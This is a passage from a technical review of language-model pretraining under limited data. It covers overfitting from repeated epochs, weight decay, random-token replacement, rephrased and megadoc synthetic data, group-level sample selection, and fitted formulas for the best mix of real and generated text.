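Shin and Kim (2026), in *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data*, trained a 134-million-parameter model from scratch on 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text. Its held-out loss reached a minimum of 4.97 near epoch 5 and had risen to 7.80 by epoch 32. In perplexity, that is a rise from about 144 to about 2,440. The corpus was ordinary web text, so this is plain overfitting and not a fault of generated data. (The figures come from a single run.)

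How soon the rise begins depends on the size of the model and the corpus. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models for up to 16 epochs and fitted a formula to the final loss. The simplest version is

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{\bigl(U(1+R)\bigr)^{\beta}} + P\,R\,\frac{N}{U}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $U$ is the number of different tokens, and $R$ is the number of passes after the first. The third term treats a repeated token as if it were new, so it keeps falling with more passes. The last term is the cost of overfitting, which rises with each pass. A widely used formula from 2023 has no such cost, so it can describe shrinking gains but not a rising loss.

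Setting the derivative with respect to $R$ to zero gives the best total number of passes:

$$1+R = \left(\frac{\beta B\,U^{1-\beta}}{P N}\right)^{1/(1+\beta)}$$

If $\beta$ is 0.3, doubling the size of the model cuts the best number of passes by about 40%, and doubling the corpus raises it by about 45%. These figures are only a rough guide, because Lovelace and colleagues got a better fit with a formula in which each extra pass carries a larger penalty than the last.

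When compute is limited, it may be better to train a larger model for fewer epochs. Lovelace and colleagues found that, with 500 million tokens and the same compute, a 2.2-billion-parameter model trained for 3 epochs reached a perplexity of 17.7, while a 700-million-parameter model trained for 10 epochs reached 20.4.

### Weight decay

Weight decay is the standard way to limit this kind of overfitting. At every training step it shrinks all the parameters slightly before adding the usual update $u$:

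$$\theta \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta - \eta\,u$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. With $\eta = 0.003$ and the usual $\lambda = 0.1$, the parameters shrink by 0.03% per step, so an old update takes about 2,300 steps to lose half its effect. With $\lambda = 1.6$, it takes about 140. Training reinforces patterns that many documents share at almost every step, but it reinforces a detail from one document only once per epoch. This is probably why strong weight decay suppresses memorised details more than general patterns.

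Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, found that the customary value is far too low for repeated data. They trained on 200 million tokens of web text. With ordinary weight decay, a 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than a 600-million-parameter one, even after they tuned the learning rate and the number of epochs. When they tuned weight decay as well, every increase in size lowered the loss. These were the best settings:

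| Model size | Epochs | Weight decay | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 16 | 0.8 | 0.003 |
| 300 million | 16 | 1.6 | 0.003 |
| 600 million | 8 | 3.2 | 0.001 |
| 1.4 billion | 8 | 3.2 | 0.001 |

Lovelace and colleagues also found that raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the overfitting coefficient $P$ by about 70%. If nothing else in the formula changed, the best number of epochs would be about 2.5 times as large. A number of epochs tuned with weak weight decay will therefore usually be too low once the developer increases weight decay.

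### Random-token replacement

Random-token replacement changes the student's input instead. Before each step, it swaps each input token, with probability $p$, for one drawn at random from the whole vocabulary, but leaves the targets unchanged. If "The film was slow but honest" becomes "The film was harbour but honest", the student still has to predict "slow" after "was" and "but" after "harbour". Each epoch uses different replacements, so the student almost never trains on the same sequence twice and can't rely on any single token.

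In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested replacing some training tokens with random ones, using a 150-million-parameter model and 75 million tokens of English web text. Without replacement, the lowest loss was 4.015, at epoch 16. Replacing 15% of the tokens lowered it to 3.841 and delayed it to epoch 28. Replacing 5% or 30% helped less, as did masking, which replaces tokens with a special marker. Combining 5% replacement with reading half the sequences backwards and sometimes predicting a token further ahead than the next one lowered the loss to 3.805. However, their weight decay was only 0.033, so some of these gains might disappear against a baseline with properly tuned weight decay.

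In Shin and Kim's Korean run, 15% replacement lowered the minimum from 4.97 to 4.84 and the loss at epoch 32 from 7.80 to 6.42. So it reduced the later rise much more than it improved the best checkpoint. They explain this by working out what replacement does to the student's predictions. Suppose each token depends only on the one before it. A student that sees the token $c$ can't be sure that $c$ is genuine, so its best prediction is a compromise:

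$$Q_c = \alpha_c P_c + (1-\alpha_c)\,\pi, \qquad \alpha_c = \frac{(1-p)\,\pi(c)}{(1-p)\,\pi(c) + p\,q(c)}$$

Here $P_c$ is the true distribution of the next token after $c$, $\pi$ is the overall frequency of each token in the corpus, and $q$ is the distribution of the random replacements. With $p = 0.15$ and a vocabulary of 64,000, a token that makes up 1% of the text is almost certainly genuine when it appears, but one that makes up 0.001% is genuine only 78% of the time. The prediction after the rarer token therefore moves 22% of the way towards the corpus average.

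This drawback affects the student from the start of training, but the benefit appears only when the student would otherwise be overfitting. For a 336-million-parameter model trained for two epochs, replacement raised the lowest loss by 0.06 on both Korean and Japanese web text. With eight epochs, it lowered the loss by 0.17 on Korean (with large variation between seeds) and by 0.10 on Japanese. The method is therefore of little use to a developer who plans only a few epochs.

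Replacement doesn't stop the model from memorising. In tests on artificial sequences, models trained with replacement reproduced more of their training passages exactly. For one source, the share rose from 55% to 79%, even though the loss on held-out sequences was lower. Replacement also helps when weight decay is stronger. When Shin and Kim raised weight decay to 0.5, replacement still removed 46% of the later rise in loss on Korean text and 39% on program code.

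Replacement lowered the average final loss on nine of their ten real corpora, though the effect was within noise for two sets of database queries. The exception, a set of census records in a fixed format, was more repetitive than any of 64 other collections of text and code they measured. None of the ten corpora came from a language model. A generator that puts every document into the same template may produce text closer to the census records than to web pages, so replacement is worth testing on a small run first.

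### Adding rephrases to a fixed set of documents

Rephrases can also delay overfitting, because the student sees the same content in different words. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, by largely the same researchers as the 2025 work on weight decay, gives the most careful measurement. Llama 3.1 8B rewrote each of 164,000 web documents (200 million tokens in total) up to 32 times as an encyclopedia article. A student with 300 million parameters, trained on the real documents alone with epochs and weight decay tuned, had a loss of 3.55 on real held-out text. Adding rephrases lowered the loss to 3.41, where it appeared to level off near 32 rephrases per document.

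Each training sequence came from one of two streams. The first held the real documents, and the second held all the rephrases plus another copy of the real documents. The mixing fraction is the share of each batch that comes from the second stream. The developer also sets the number of passes through the first stream, and training ends after the last pass. The best mixing fraction was 0.75 for every rephrase count, but the other settings changed. The last column of this table is calculated from the average lengths of the documents and rephrases.

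| Rephrases per document | Passes over the real stream | Weight decay | Passes over the stream with rephrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.8 | 7.2 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.8 | 4.3 |
| 16 | 16 | 0.4 | 4.7 |
| 32 | 16 | 0.4 | 2.5 |

With more rephrases, the student could make more passes over the real documents before overfitting, and it needed less weight decay. Without rephrases, the best weight decay for a student of this size was 1.6 in the 2025 experiments. The rephrases seem to provide some regularisation themselves.

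The loss fell steadily only because the researchers retuned these settings at each rephrase count. A run with 32 rephrases can always use the same settings as a run with 16 but make fewer passes over the rephrases, so with proper tuning the extra rephrases should almost never raise the loss.

Mixing real documents and rephrases in a single shuffled pile doesn't ensure this. A rephrase has 708 tokens on average, so one version of every document adds about 116 million tokens. Real text would make up 46% of the tokens with two rephrases per document but only 5% with 32. If the loss got worse, the developer couldn't tell whether the extra versions were useless or the student was seeing too little real text. Fixing the number of epochs causes a similar problem, as it did in the film-review experiment.

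### When the plateau belongs to the recipe

The researchers then moved the plateau in two ways. Both turn the many versions of a document into one very long document, called a megadoc.

They joined all the rephrases of a document end to end and put the original last. The student therefore learned to predict each version with earlier ones as context, and finally to predict the detailed original from its simpler rewrites. With 32 rephrases, the joined text is almost 24,000 tokens long, but the student's context window held only 4,096 tokens, or about five versions.

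**Inserting reasoning.** They cut the original into equal pieces and had the generator write a short explanation at each cut. Each explanation supplied background knowledge and reasoning that led from the text before the cut to the text after it. The explanations averaged 424 tokens.

With 32 generated texts per document, the results were:

| Arrangement | Data efficiency | Best passes over the real stream | Best mixing fraction |
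|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rephrases | 1.48 | 16 | 0.75 |
| Joined rephrases | 1.64 | 32 | 0.90 |
| Inserted reasoning | 1.80 | 32 | 0.90 |

Data efficiency is the factor by which a developer would have to multiply the real data to reach the same loss without generated text. The researchers calculated it from a curve they had fitted to earlier runs, $L = 1.30/D^{0.23} + 1.89$, with $D$ in billions of tokens. A loss of 3.55 corresponds to $D = 0.346$ and a loss of 3.41 to $D = 0.507$. The ratio is 1.47, which matches the reported 1.48 up to rounding. The best megadocs lowered the loss by a further 0.07.

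Joining is the cleaner of the two tests because it uses the same kind of rephrases and changes only their order. Results with separate rephrases had levelled off at 3.41, but the rephrases must have contained more to learn, since the student learned more from them when they were arranged differently. The test with inserted reasoning is harder to interpret because the generator can add knowledge that wasn't in the documents.

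Much of the advantage came from longer training. Going through the real stream 32 times at a mixing fraction of 0.90 takes five times as many steps as going through it 16 times at 0.75. With the settings that were best for separate rephrases, megadocs still gave a lower loss, but their lead no longer grew with the number of rephrases. The best settings for both kinds of megadoc were the highest the researchers allowed, so even longer training might have helped.

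A plateau can therefore come from the training recipe rather than the data. Two other changes to the recipe also kept results improving for longer: Focal Rewriting, described earlier, and combining several students. In the 2025 experiments, averaging the predictions of three separately trained 300-million-parameter students gave a lower loss than the estimated limit for a single student of any size. Rephrases lowered the estimated limit for such combinations by at least another 0.12, so their benefit adds to that of averaging.

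All of this assumes that real data is scarcer than compute. A developer limited to a fixed number of training steps may not be able to use the longer schedules that megadocs need.

### Replacing documents with more versions of fewer documents

In the megadoc experiment, the number of real documents stayed the same and each extra rephrase made the dataset larger. The outcome can be very different if the dataset size is fixed and extra rephrases replace other documents. Jiao and Xiong (2026), in *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals*, tested this with three pools of 716,800 rephrased sequences each, containing 1, 10 and 50 rephrases per source document. They selected 102,400 sequences from each pool in several ways and trained a 400-million-parameter student on them for 200 steps. The student had already trained on several billion rephrased tokens.

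Random selection shows the effect of the rephrase count most directly. The scores below are averages over five multiple-choice tests and three tests in which the student writes its own answer:

| Rephrases per source | Sources in the pool | Multiple choice | Free-form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | – | 33.0 | 24.1 |
| 1 | 716,800 | 33.3 | 25.5 |
| 10 | 71,680 | 33.5 | 23.0 |
| 50 | 14,336 | 34.1 | 18.2 |

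With 50 rephrases per source, the free-form score fell by about a quarter from its starting point, while the multiple-choice score rose slightly. A developer who used only multiple-choice tests would have picked the worst pool. Ten rephrases per source also did a little harm, but the difference is small and comes from single runs, so it could be noise.

Part of the damage may come from the lack of real text. Jiao and Xiong trained only on rephrases, whereas the megadoc student also trained on the original documents. Their experiment is still a good reason to use every suitable source document before making many versions of any of them.

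### Scoring samples together

Developers often generate more rephrases than they need and keep the best. Most methods score each sample separately, for example by how much training on it lowers the loss on a small reference set. This works badly for near-duplicates, because two of them can both score well even if the second adds nothing to the first.

Take two rephrases of the same article, A and A′, and an unrelated document, B. Training on A alone lowers the reference loss by 0.10, as does training on A′ alone, while training on B alone lowers it by 0.08. If the developer can keep only two, individual scores favour A and A′. But suppose the student takes one training step on both samples in a pair, averaging their gradients. A and A′ pull it in the same direction, so the loss still falls by only 0.10. A and B correct different errors and might lower it by 0.14. A group score measures this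 joint effect:

$$I(G) = L_{\text{ref}}(\text{after training on } G) - L_{\text{ref}}(\text{before})$$

Negative scores are good. Measuring it for every possible group would be far too expensive, so practical methods build a group one sample at a time. GREATS, one of the methods in the comparison, scores a candidate $z$ by

$$\phi_z = g_z \cdot g_{\text{ref}} - \eta\; g_z \cdot \sum_{z' \in G} g_{z'}$$

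where $g_z$ is the gradient for the candidate and $g_{\text{ref}}$ the gradient for the reference set. The first part is the candidate's individual score. The second is a penalty for pulling in the same direction as samples already in the group. Once A is in, A′ gets a large penalty and B gets almost none. GMRel, another group method, trains a small model to predict a sample's usefulness and lowers that prediction if the sample resembles those already chosen.

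These are the average scores over all eight tests. The student scored 29.65 before this training.

| Selection method | 1 rephrase | 10 rephrases | 50 rephrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 30.38 | 29.58 | 28.10 |
| Individual: gradient similarity | 28.92 | 28.04 | 26.99 |
| Individual: educational value | 30.31 | 28.66 | 26.79 |
| Individual: shared words | 29.50 | 28.40 | 28.02 |
| Group: GMRel | 31.36 | 30.40 | 27.67 |
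| Group: GREATS | 31.87 | 30.27 | 27.90 |

The two group methods did best with 1 and 10 rephrases per source, and no individual method beat random selection in any pool. With 50 rephrases, every method left the student worse than it started. Jiao and Xiong report that tripling GMRel's penalty for similarity raised its score with 50 rephrases by 4.7%, to above the starting score. But a 4.7% rise from 27.67 would give only 28.97, so the 4.7% must come from some other comparison.

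The group methods lead almost entirely because of one reading test, SQuAD. With one rephrase per source, GREATS raised the SQuAD score from 7.5 to 24.2, which accounts for nearly all its gain over the starting model. Averaged over the other seven tests, random selection scored 33.3 and GREATS 33.0. Random selection was also ahead on those seven tests with 10 rephrases. The results are reasonable evidence that choosing by individual score can do harm, but much weaker evidence that group selection beats random selection for most purposes.

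In a separate experiment, Jiao and Xiong measured group scores directly. They built 1,000 groups of 5,120 rephrased sequences, all with nearly the same average individual score but covering between one and twenty topics. They then trained the student on 40 groups chosen by group score, by individual score or at random:

| Groups chosen by | Gain on free-form tests | Gain on multiple-choice tests |
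|---|---|---|
| Group score | 16.9% | About 4% |
| Individual score | 6.3% | About 4% |
| Random | 4.7% | About 4% |

The gains are relative to the student's starting scores. On multiple-choice tests, all three methods gained between 3.8% and 4.8%. Individual scores could hardly help here, because the researchers had deliberately made them almost equal. The experiment therefore shows that group scores contain extra information, but it doesn't show how often individual scores fail on ordinary data. SQuAD again accounted for about 70% of the free-form gain. With groups twice as large, group scores produced a free-form gain of 9.1%, compared with 7.2% for random choice.

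Few developers will need to measure group scores for a whole dataset. Limiting the number of versions per source takes much less compute and removes most near-duplicates. For developers who do want group scores, Jiao and Xiong reduced the compute needed by measuring them only for the groups whose samples have the most varied gradients, where averaged individual scores are least reliable. By measuring a fifth of the groups this way, they found 75% of the best tenth.

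### Choosing the number of versions, epochs and weight decay together

A developer could also use the loss during training to decide when to add versions. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) train on the real documents and one set of generated versions until an epoch fails to improve on the best reference loss of the previous two. They then retrain the generator to write text that helps the current student, add a new version of every document, and continue. They stop when a whole round brings no improvement, which took three rounds in their experiments. Judged by final accuracy, the method was equivalent to having 3.4 to 5.2 times as many real tokens as plain repetition was. However, all nine of their tests were multiple choice, the kind of test that didn't reveal the damage in Jiao and Xiong's pools.

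In the megadoc experiment, the researchers used an easily copied search to choose the settings for a fixed generator. They allowed three learning rates, four values of weight decay, six epoch counts and three mixing fractions, which makes 216 combinations. They started from a good guess and trained with each neighbouring combination, which differed by one step in one value. They then moved to the best neighbour and repeated the process until no neighbour was better. Each round needs at most eight new runs.

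The same search can be part of a larger procedure:

1. Tune epochs, learning rate and weight decay on the real documents alone. Include weight decay of at least 1.6 for pretraining on repeated data. Otherwise rephrases may get the credit for fixing a poorly regularised baseline.
2. Use all the suitable source documents, then generate two versions of each. Keep the real documents in a separate stream so that their share doesn't change by accident.
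3. Run the neighbour search with these versions, using loss on the real held-out set. Also try at least one run that doubles both epochs and weight decay, because a search that changes one setting at a time can miss an improvement that needs two changes.
4. Double the number of versions, keeping the old ones, and search again from the previous best settings. Expect more epochs and less weight decay to work best.
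5. If the best value of any setting is at the edge of the range, widen the range before calling the result a plateau.
6. When two doublings in a row bring no gain larger than the variation between seeds, try joining the versions of each document. If that helps, the recipe was the limit. If it doesn't, new source documents are probably a better use of money than more versions.
7. Test random-token replacement last, at rates of 5% and 15%, and only if the chosen run makes more than a few passes. Allow a patience of about five evaluations. In Shin and Kim's runs, stopping at the first evaluation without improvement missed the true minimum in 79 of 174 cases, mostly in runs with replacement, because their loss fell more slowly.
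8. Compare the final candidates over several seeds, with complete learning-rate schedules, and include tests in which the student writes its own answers.

These values may not carry over to larger projects. The megadoc settings come from a 300-million-parameter student and 200 million real tokens, and a larger student on the same documents will probably need fewer epochs and more weight decay. It may also gain more from the rephrases. Rephrases and megadocs lowered the loss of a 1.5-billion-parameter student trained on the same data by at least 0.06 more than they lowered the smaller student's loss, even without a full search for the best settings.

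## How much real data to mix in and when to stop generating

Published estimates of the best synthetic fraction for pretraining range from 0% to 100%. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers measured, how good their real text was, whether it was running out, and whether they counted the cost of generating synthetic text.

### Why two large studies disagree

Kang and colleagues trained over a thousand student models on mixtures of generated text and unfiltered web pages, and measured each one's loss on varied English text without code or maths. Students trained only on rephrased pages learned no faster than those trained on plain web text, and students trained only on textbook-style text did worse. But with larger data budgets, students trained on one third rephrased and two thirds real text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than those trained on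 web text alone.

About 400 of these runs tested different fractions of synthetic text to find the best one. For encyclopedia-style rephrases, the best fraction was about 30% at every scale. For question-and-answer rephrases, it fell from about 50% to 30% as the student models and datasets grew, and for textbook-style text it was often below 5% at small scales. The 30% figure is approximate because the runs tested 20% and 50% but nothing in between. In the main experiments, mixtures with one third and two thirds rephrased text had similar losses.

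Niklaus and colleagues used filtered web pages and scored their students on twelve benchmarks instead. In the FinePhrase experiments described earlier, they compared training only on rephrases with an equal mixture of rephrases and real pages:

| Format of rephrases | Rephrases only | Half real text |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| FAQs | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
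| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

The mixture scored higher than rephrases alone for all four formats, but the difference for maths is smaller than the variation between random seeds. The students trained only on rephrases may also have seen more repeated text, since each experiment rephrased about 10.5 billion tokens and training used 21 billion. When Niklaus and colleagues varied the synthetic fraction from 10% to 90%, scores peaked between 60% and 80%, about twice the fraction that Kang and colleagues recommend.

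The choice of measure probably explains much of this difference. Rephrasing pages as tables with a question and answer raised the score on the SQuAD v2 reading test by 18.7 points over a student trained on DCLM. On HellaSwag, where the student picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, the score fell from 9.25 to 7.66. The SQuAD gain greatly raises an average over benchmarks. Loss on human prose doesn't measure how well the student answers questions, so it favours more real text.

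The quality of the real half also mattered. Mixing tutorials made from high-quality pages with high-quality web text gave a score of 14.30, compared with 13.61 for low-quality web text and 12.99 for Cosmopedia, which is also generated.

### A formula that includes the cost of generating

Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, fitted a formula for the student's final loss, in bits per byte:

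$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E(R) + F(R,D,T)$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the total number of training tokens, $R$ is the synthetic fraction and $T$ is the number of real tokens available. The first two terms shrink as the student and its training set grow. Neither depends on whether the tokens are generated or real, so in this formula rephrases change the level the loss approaches but not how quickly it gets there.

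That level is the third term:

$$E(R) = E_0 - \lambda_n \ln\bigl(1-(1-\rho_n)R\bigr) - \lambda_s \ln\bigl(\rho_s+(1-\rho_s)R\bigr)$$

The formula approximates the KL divergence between the validation text and the training mixture, the same floor as in the four-outcome example. It divides the validation text into a part that real training text covers better, with weight $\lambda_n$, and a part that rephrases cover better, with weight $\lambda_s$. In the first part, $\rho_n$ is the density of rephrases relative to real text. In the second, $\rho_s$ is the density of real text relative to rephrases. Increasing $R$ therefore raises the loss on the first part and lowers it on the second.

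If the validation text has the same distribution as the real training text, the second part disappears and the best fraction of synthetic data is zero. Much of the theory on model collapse assumes that the two distributions match. Kang et al. and Roberts et al. both validated on text that differed from their real training data, so rephrases could help even when real text was plentiful.

The last term is the cost of repeating real text:

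$$F = P(1-R)^s\left(\frac{(1-R)D}{T}-1\right)_+$$

The fraction inside the brackets is the number of passes over the real text, and the plus sign means the term is zero until the student starts a second pass. The term is the overfitting penalty that Lovelace and colleagues proposed, multiplied by a factor that shrinks it when rephrases dilute the repetition.

The compute budget has to cover both training and generation:

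$$C = 6ND + 4N_r R D$$

where $N_r$ is the number of parameters in the generator. Compute is in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations. Training takes about $6N$ of them per token. Rephrasing takes about $2N_r$ per token to read the source and $2N_r$ to write the new version, assuming that the two are equally long. The formula leaves out the cost of training the generator.

In their first setting, Roberts and colleagues had more real text than they needed. It came from FineWeb-Edu, a set of educational web pages, and the rephrases came from FinePhrase, whose generator has 1.7 billion parameters. They validated on Paloma, a collection of 16 kinds of text. These are the changes in $E(R)$, relative to real text alone, calculated from their fitted values:

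| Synthetic fraction | Change in floor, bits per byte |
|---|---|
| 10% | −0.076 |
| 20% | −0.081 |
| 33% | −0.082 |
| 50% | −0.080 |
| 67% | −0.074 |
| 90% | −0.053 |
| 100% | −0.015 |

The curve reaches its minimum at 33% rephrases, but a 10% share already brings more than nine tenths of the gain, and shares from 20% to 50% are about equally good. This would explain why Kang and colleagues saw little difference between one third and two thirds. The curve is least certain near zero, because the fitted $\rho_s$ ended at the lowest value the researchers allowed.

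If generation took no compute, 33% rephrased data would be best at every budget. But generating a rephrased token takes about twice as much compute as training on it for the 0.55-billion-parameter student that suits a budget of $10^{19}$ FLOPs, and only 5% as much for a 22-billion-parameter student. The best fraction on Paloma therefore rises from under 10% at $3 \times 10^{18}$ FLOPs to 32% at $10^{22}$. A developer who downloads existing rephrases doesn't spend this compute and can ignore the lower figures for small students.

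A larger generator also uses more compute without necessarily helping. Kang and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model produced better rephrases than a 3-billion one, but a 70-billion one brought no further gain.

### The best fraction depends on the measure

Roberts and colleagues tested their prediction by training four students with 21.9 billion parameters on 76 billion tokens each. Each run used 33 times as much compute as the largest runs in the fit. All columns except the last are in bits per byte, where lower is better.

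| Synthetic fraction | Paloma | Questions and answers | Maths | Code | Accuracy on questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.061 | 0.731 | 1.328 | 1.042 | 61.9% |
| 32% | 0.983 | 0.700 | 0.842 | 0.587 | 62.2% |
| 50% | 0.988 | 0.698 | 0.820 | 0.568 | 62.0% |
| 100% | 1.052 | 0.719 | 0.800 | 0.529 | 59.4% |

The predicted best fraction of rephrased data, 32%, had the lowest loss on Paloma, and the result was within 1.1% of the forecast. For questions and answers, the formula predicts a best fraction of about 75%. For maths and code it predicts 100%, although going from no rephrases to 32% gives about nine tenths of the gain. Accuracy on questions alone shows almost no difference between 0%, 32% and 50%.

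The result for code reflects the contents of FineWeb-Edu more than the effect of rephrasing. FineWeb-Edu contains little code, while the generator had trained on a lot of it. Less than 1% of the lines in the rephrases are code, but that was enough to halve the loss. A developer who already has a good collection of real code would probably want a much lower fraction of rephrased data. The formula is also less reliable for code. In a run at the predicted optimum, the loss was 32% higher than forecast.

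Even the Paloma result depends heavily on text that the real corpus lacked. At 32% rephrases, programming languages, one of the 16 sources, account for a third of the average improvement, and five social-media sources account for another 43%. On C4 and RefinedWeb, two collections of ordinary web pages, the best fraction stayed at zero across the budgets Roberts and colleagues tested. So 32% is the best compromise for a broad average, but a developer who cares only about ordinary web prose may not need rephrases while real text is plentiful.

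A better real corpus lowers the best fraction of synthetic data further. Roberts and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with DCLM in place of FineWeb-Edu, using students of about 0.6 billion parameters. The best fraction was about 8%, even though they didn't count the cost of generation, and the gain was only 0.006 bits per byte.

### When real text runs out

In a second setting, Roberts and colleagues used only 5 billion real tokens. For each student, they trained a generator of the same size on one pass over those tokens, then used 4,000 examples from a stronger model to teach it to rephrase. The generator could therefore add little knowledge that the real text didn't contain. They set each compute budget as a multiple of the compute needed for one pass of ordinary training.

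Students trained on real text alone overfitted once the budget exceeded three passes. For the 3-billion-parameter student, the best of the six fractions tested rose from 0.13 with a budget of three passes to 0.71 with a budget of 24.

The change in the number of passes over the real text is much smaller. Since the generator and the student are the same size, a budget of $W$ passes pays for

$$\frac{3W(1-R)}{3+2R}$$

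passes over the real text. That is 2.4 passes at the smallest budget and 4.7 at the largest. With eight times the compute, it was best to read the real text only about twice as often and spend most of the rest on rephrases, which by then amounted to almost 12 versions of each document. The exact fraction is uncertain because the researchers tested nothing between 0.47 and 0.71 or between 0.71 and 1.

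Rephrases seem to help more than they do if the real-only student trains for too long. With a budget of 24 passes, that student's final loss on Paloma was 1.512, compared with about 1.165 for the best mixture. But its best checkpoint had a loss of 1.241, so early stopping alone would have closed more than three quarters of the gap. At every student size, mixtures still beat the best real-only run of any length. Roberts and colleagues tuned their training settings on a small model with plenty of fresh data, so stronger regularisation might have narrowed the gap further.

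The best training data again depended on what was measured. On maths and code, mixtures of real and synthetic text did best at every budget. On question answering, the 3-billion-parameter student did better when trained on real text alone until the budget exceeded six passes, and the smallest student almost always did better that way.

The generator's quality matters more as the fraction of synthetic data rises. Roberts and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter student on rephrases from a smaller generator and from a larger one. The smaller generator gave a loss 0.011 lower than the larger one when rephrases made up 0.13 of the training data, but 0.069 higher when the student trained on rephrases alone.

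### Whether a student can do better than its generator

The 21.9-billion-parameter student trained with 32% rephrases had a lower loss than its generator on 10 of Paloma's 16 sources, with about a tenth of the generator's training compute. Its average loss across all 16 was slightly higher, at 0.983 against 0.972. The generator's loss is therefore not a hard lower limit on the student's.

This result is weaker than it may seem, because the student had 13 times as many parameters as the generator, and a student of the same size trained only on real text already beat the generator on six of the 16 sources. The comparison also uses the instruction-tuned generator, and that tuning made it worse at predicting ordinary text. The student trained with 32% rephrases beats the generator from before that tuning on only three sources.

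The experiment's 21.9-billion-parameter student gained 0.078 bits per byte from rephrases, so there is no general limit at 7 billion parameters. According to Roberts and colleagues, Tian Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) had projected in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pre-training* that paraphrasing would stop helping above that size, because they treated each paraphrased token as worth some fraction of a fresh one and the fraction fell as students got larger.

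However, the projection came from paraphrases of a fixed set of documents, while the larger student had unlimited real text and a generator that could supply information missing from that text. The experiments with 5 billion real tokens are a closer match, but they stop at 3 billion parameters, and the projection extrapolates from students of at most 600 million. It remains open whether rephrases keep helping much larger students once developers have used up their real text.

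### Mixing throughout or finishing on real data

Kang et al. and Roberts et al. kept the proportions of real and generated text constant throughout training. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Li and Zou, 2026) compares a constant mix with training on generated data first and real data afterwards.

The theory concerns linear regression, and a single parameter illustrates it. Suppose the correct parameter is $\theta$, but generated labels follow $\theta+\delta$. A student trained on a mixture with synthetic fraction $p$ settles at $\theta+p\delta$, so its squared error never falls below $p^2\delta^2$. If a third of the data are generated, an error of $\delta^2/9$ remains however much data is used for training. A student that finishes training on real data moves towards $\theta$, and its error approaches zero.

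Generated data can still help in that second arrangement by providing a better starting point. If the student begins at $w_0$ and trains on $M$ generated samples whose labels have noise variance $\sigma^2$, the first stage is worthwhile exactly when

$$\delta^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{M} < (w_0-\theta)^2$$

With a starting squared error of 4, a squared mismatch of 1 and a noise variance of 600, the student needs more than 200 generated samples to improve. If the squared mismatch were 4 or more, no number of samples would be enough.

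Li and Zou trained a 16-million-parameter language model on Wikipedia text and text generated by DistilGPT-2, a small language model. When generated text made up 30%, 60% or 90% of the mix throughout training, validation loss stayed higher than after the same number of steps on real text alone. In long runs, putting the generated text first brought the loss close to the result for real text alone.

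In a separate test they kept the amount of real text fixed and added a first stage of 25 to 200 million generated tokens. They changed the generator's quality through its sampling temperature and the length of its prompts:

- Text from the good setting lowered the final loss, and more of it helped more.
- Text from the medium setting helped a little, but only in larger amounts.
- Text from the poor setting left the student worse off even after it had trained on the real text.

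This second test didn't include mixing, so it doesn't show which order is better with a good generator. The validation text also came from the same source as the real training text, and in that case the formula above gives a best fraction of zero. The result makes finishing on real text worth a pilot run, but it doesn't contradict the gains from mixing in the larger studies. In the earlier FewGen experiments, training on real text first and synthetic text second beat mixing. However, FewGen had only 16 real examples per label, which may be too few for a useful final stage.

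### Replacing human examples in fine-tuning

In the older fine-tuning study by Ashok and May, results barely fell until 90% of the human examples were gone. The fitted curve for pretraining has a similar shape. Going from 50% to 90% rephrases raises the floor by 0.028 bits per byte, and going from 90% to 100% raises it by 0.037. In both cases, removing the last tenth of the real data does more harm than removing a larger share earlier, because that tenth covers things the generated data hardly contain.

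Ashok and May also estimated how many generated examples it takes to replace human ones. They trained students on generated sets of increasing size and fitted

$$y = a_0 + a_1 \ln x$$

where $x$ is the number of examples and $y$ is performance. Then they added 200 human examples to a generated set and used the curve to find how large a purely generated set would have to be for the same result. On WANLI, where the student judges whether one sentence follows from another, it took more than 17,000 additional generated examples, or at least 85 for each human one. At that rate, human labelling is the better buy if a human example costs less than 85 times as much as a generated one.

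On FairyTaleQA, a set of questions about children's stories, the estimate was 200,000 examples. Ashok and May advise against taking such numbers literally, because the curve is so flat that a small error in $y$ changes $x$ greatly, and the estimate can lie far beyond the largest set they trained on. They generated their data with GPT-3.5, and a current model would probably require fewer examples. The thresholds that Du and colleagues proposed for fine-tuning are too inconsistent to answer the question.

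### When to stop generating

*Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (Zeyu Qin, Qingxiu Dong and colleagues, 2025), known as the SynthLLM study, gives the best-known figure for a limit on quantity. According to Roberts and colleagues, it continued the training of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on generated maths text, and the gains levelled off near 300 billion tokens. Larger models reached that plateau with fewer tokens. The figure comes from one subject and one 123-billion-parameter generator, with no real text in the mixture, so it isn't a target for other projects.

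Adding more generated data can also leave a model worse than if it had been trained without any. *Diffusion-Based Synthetic Data Pretraining for Enhancing Activity Recognition* (2026) describes a classifier that recognises eating and drinking from sensor data. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) was 86.6% without generated data. Training on generated data first and real data afterwards raised this to 90.6%, but doubling the generated data lowered it to 83.4%, even though training still ended on real data. The researchers suggest that the extra samples were redundant or that the classifier learned the generator's patterns from them.

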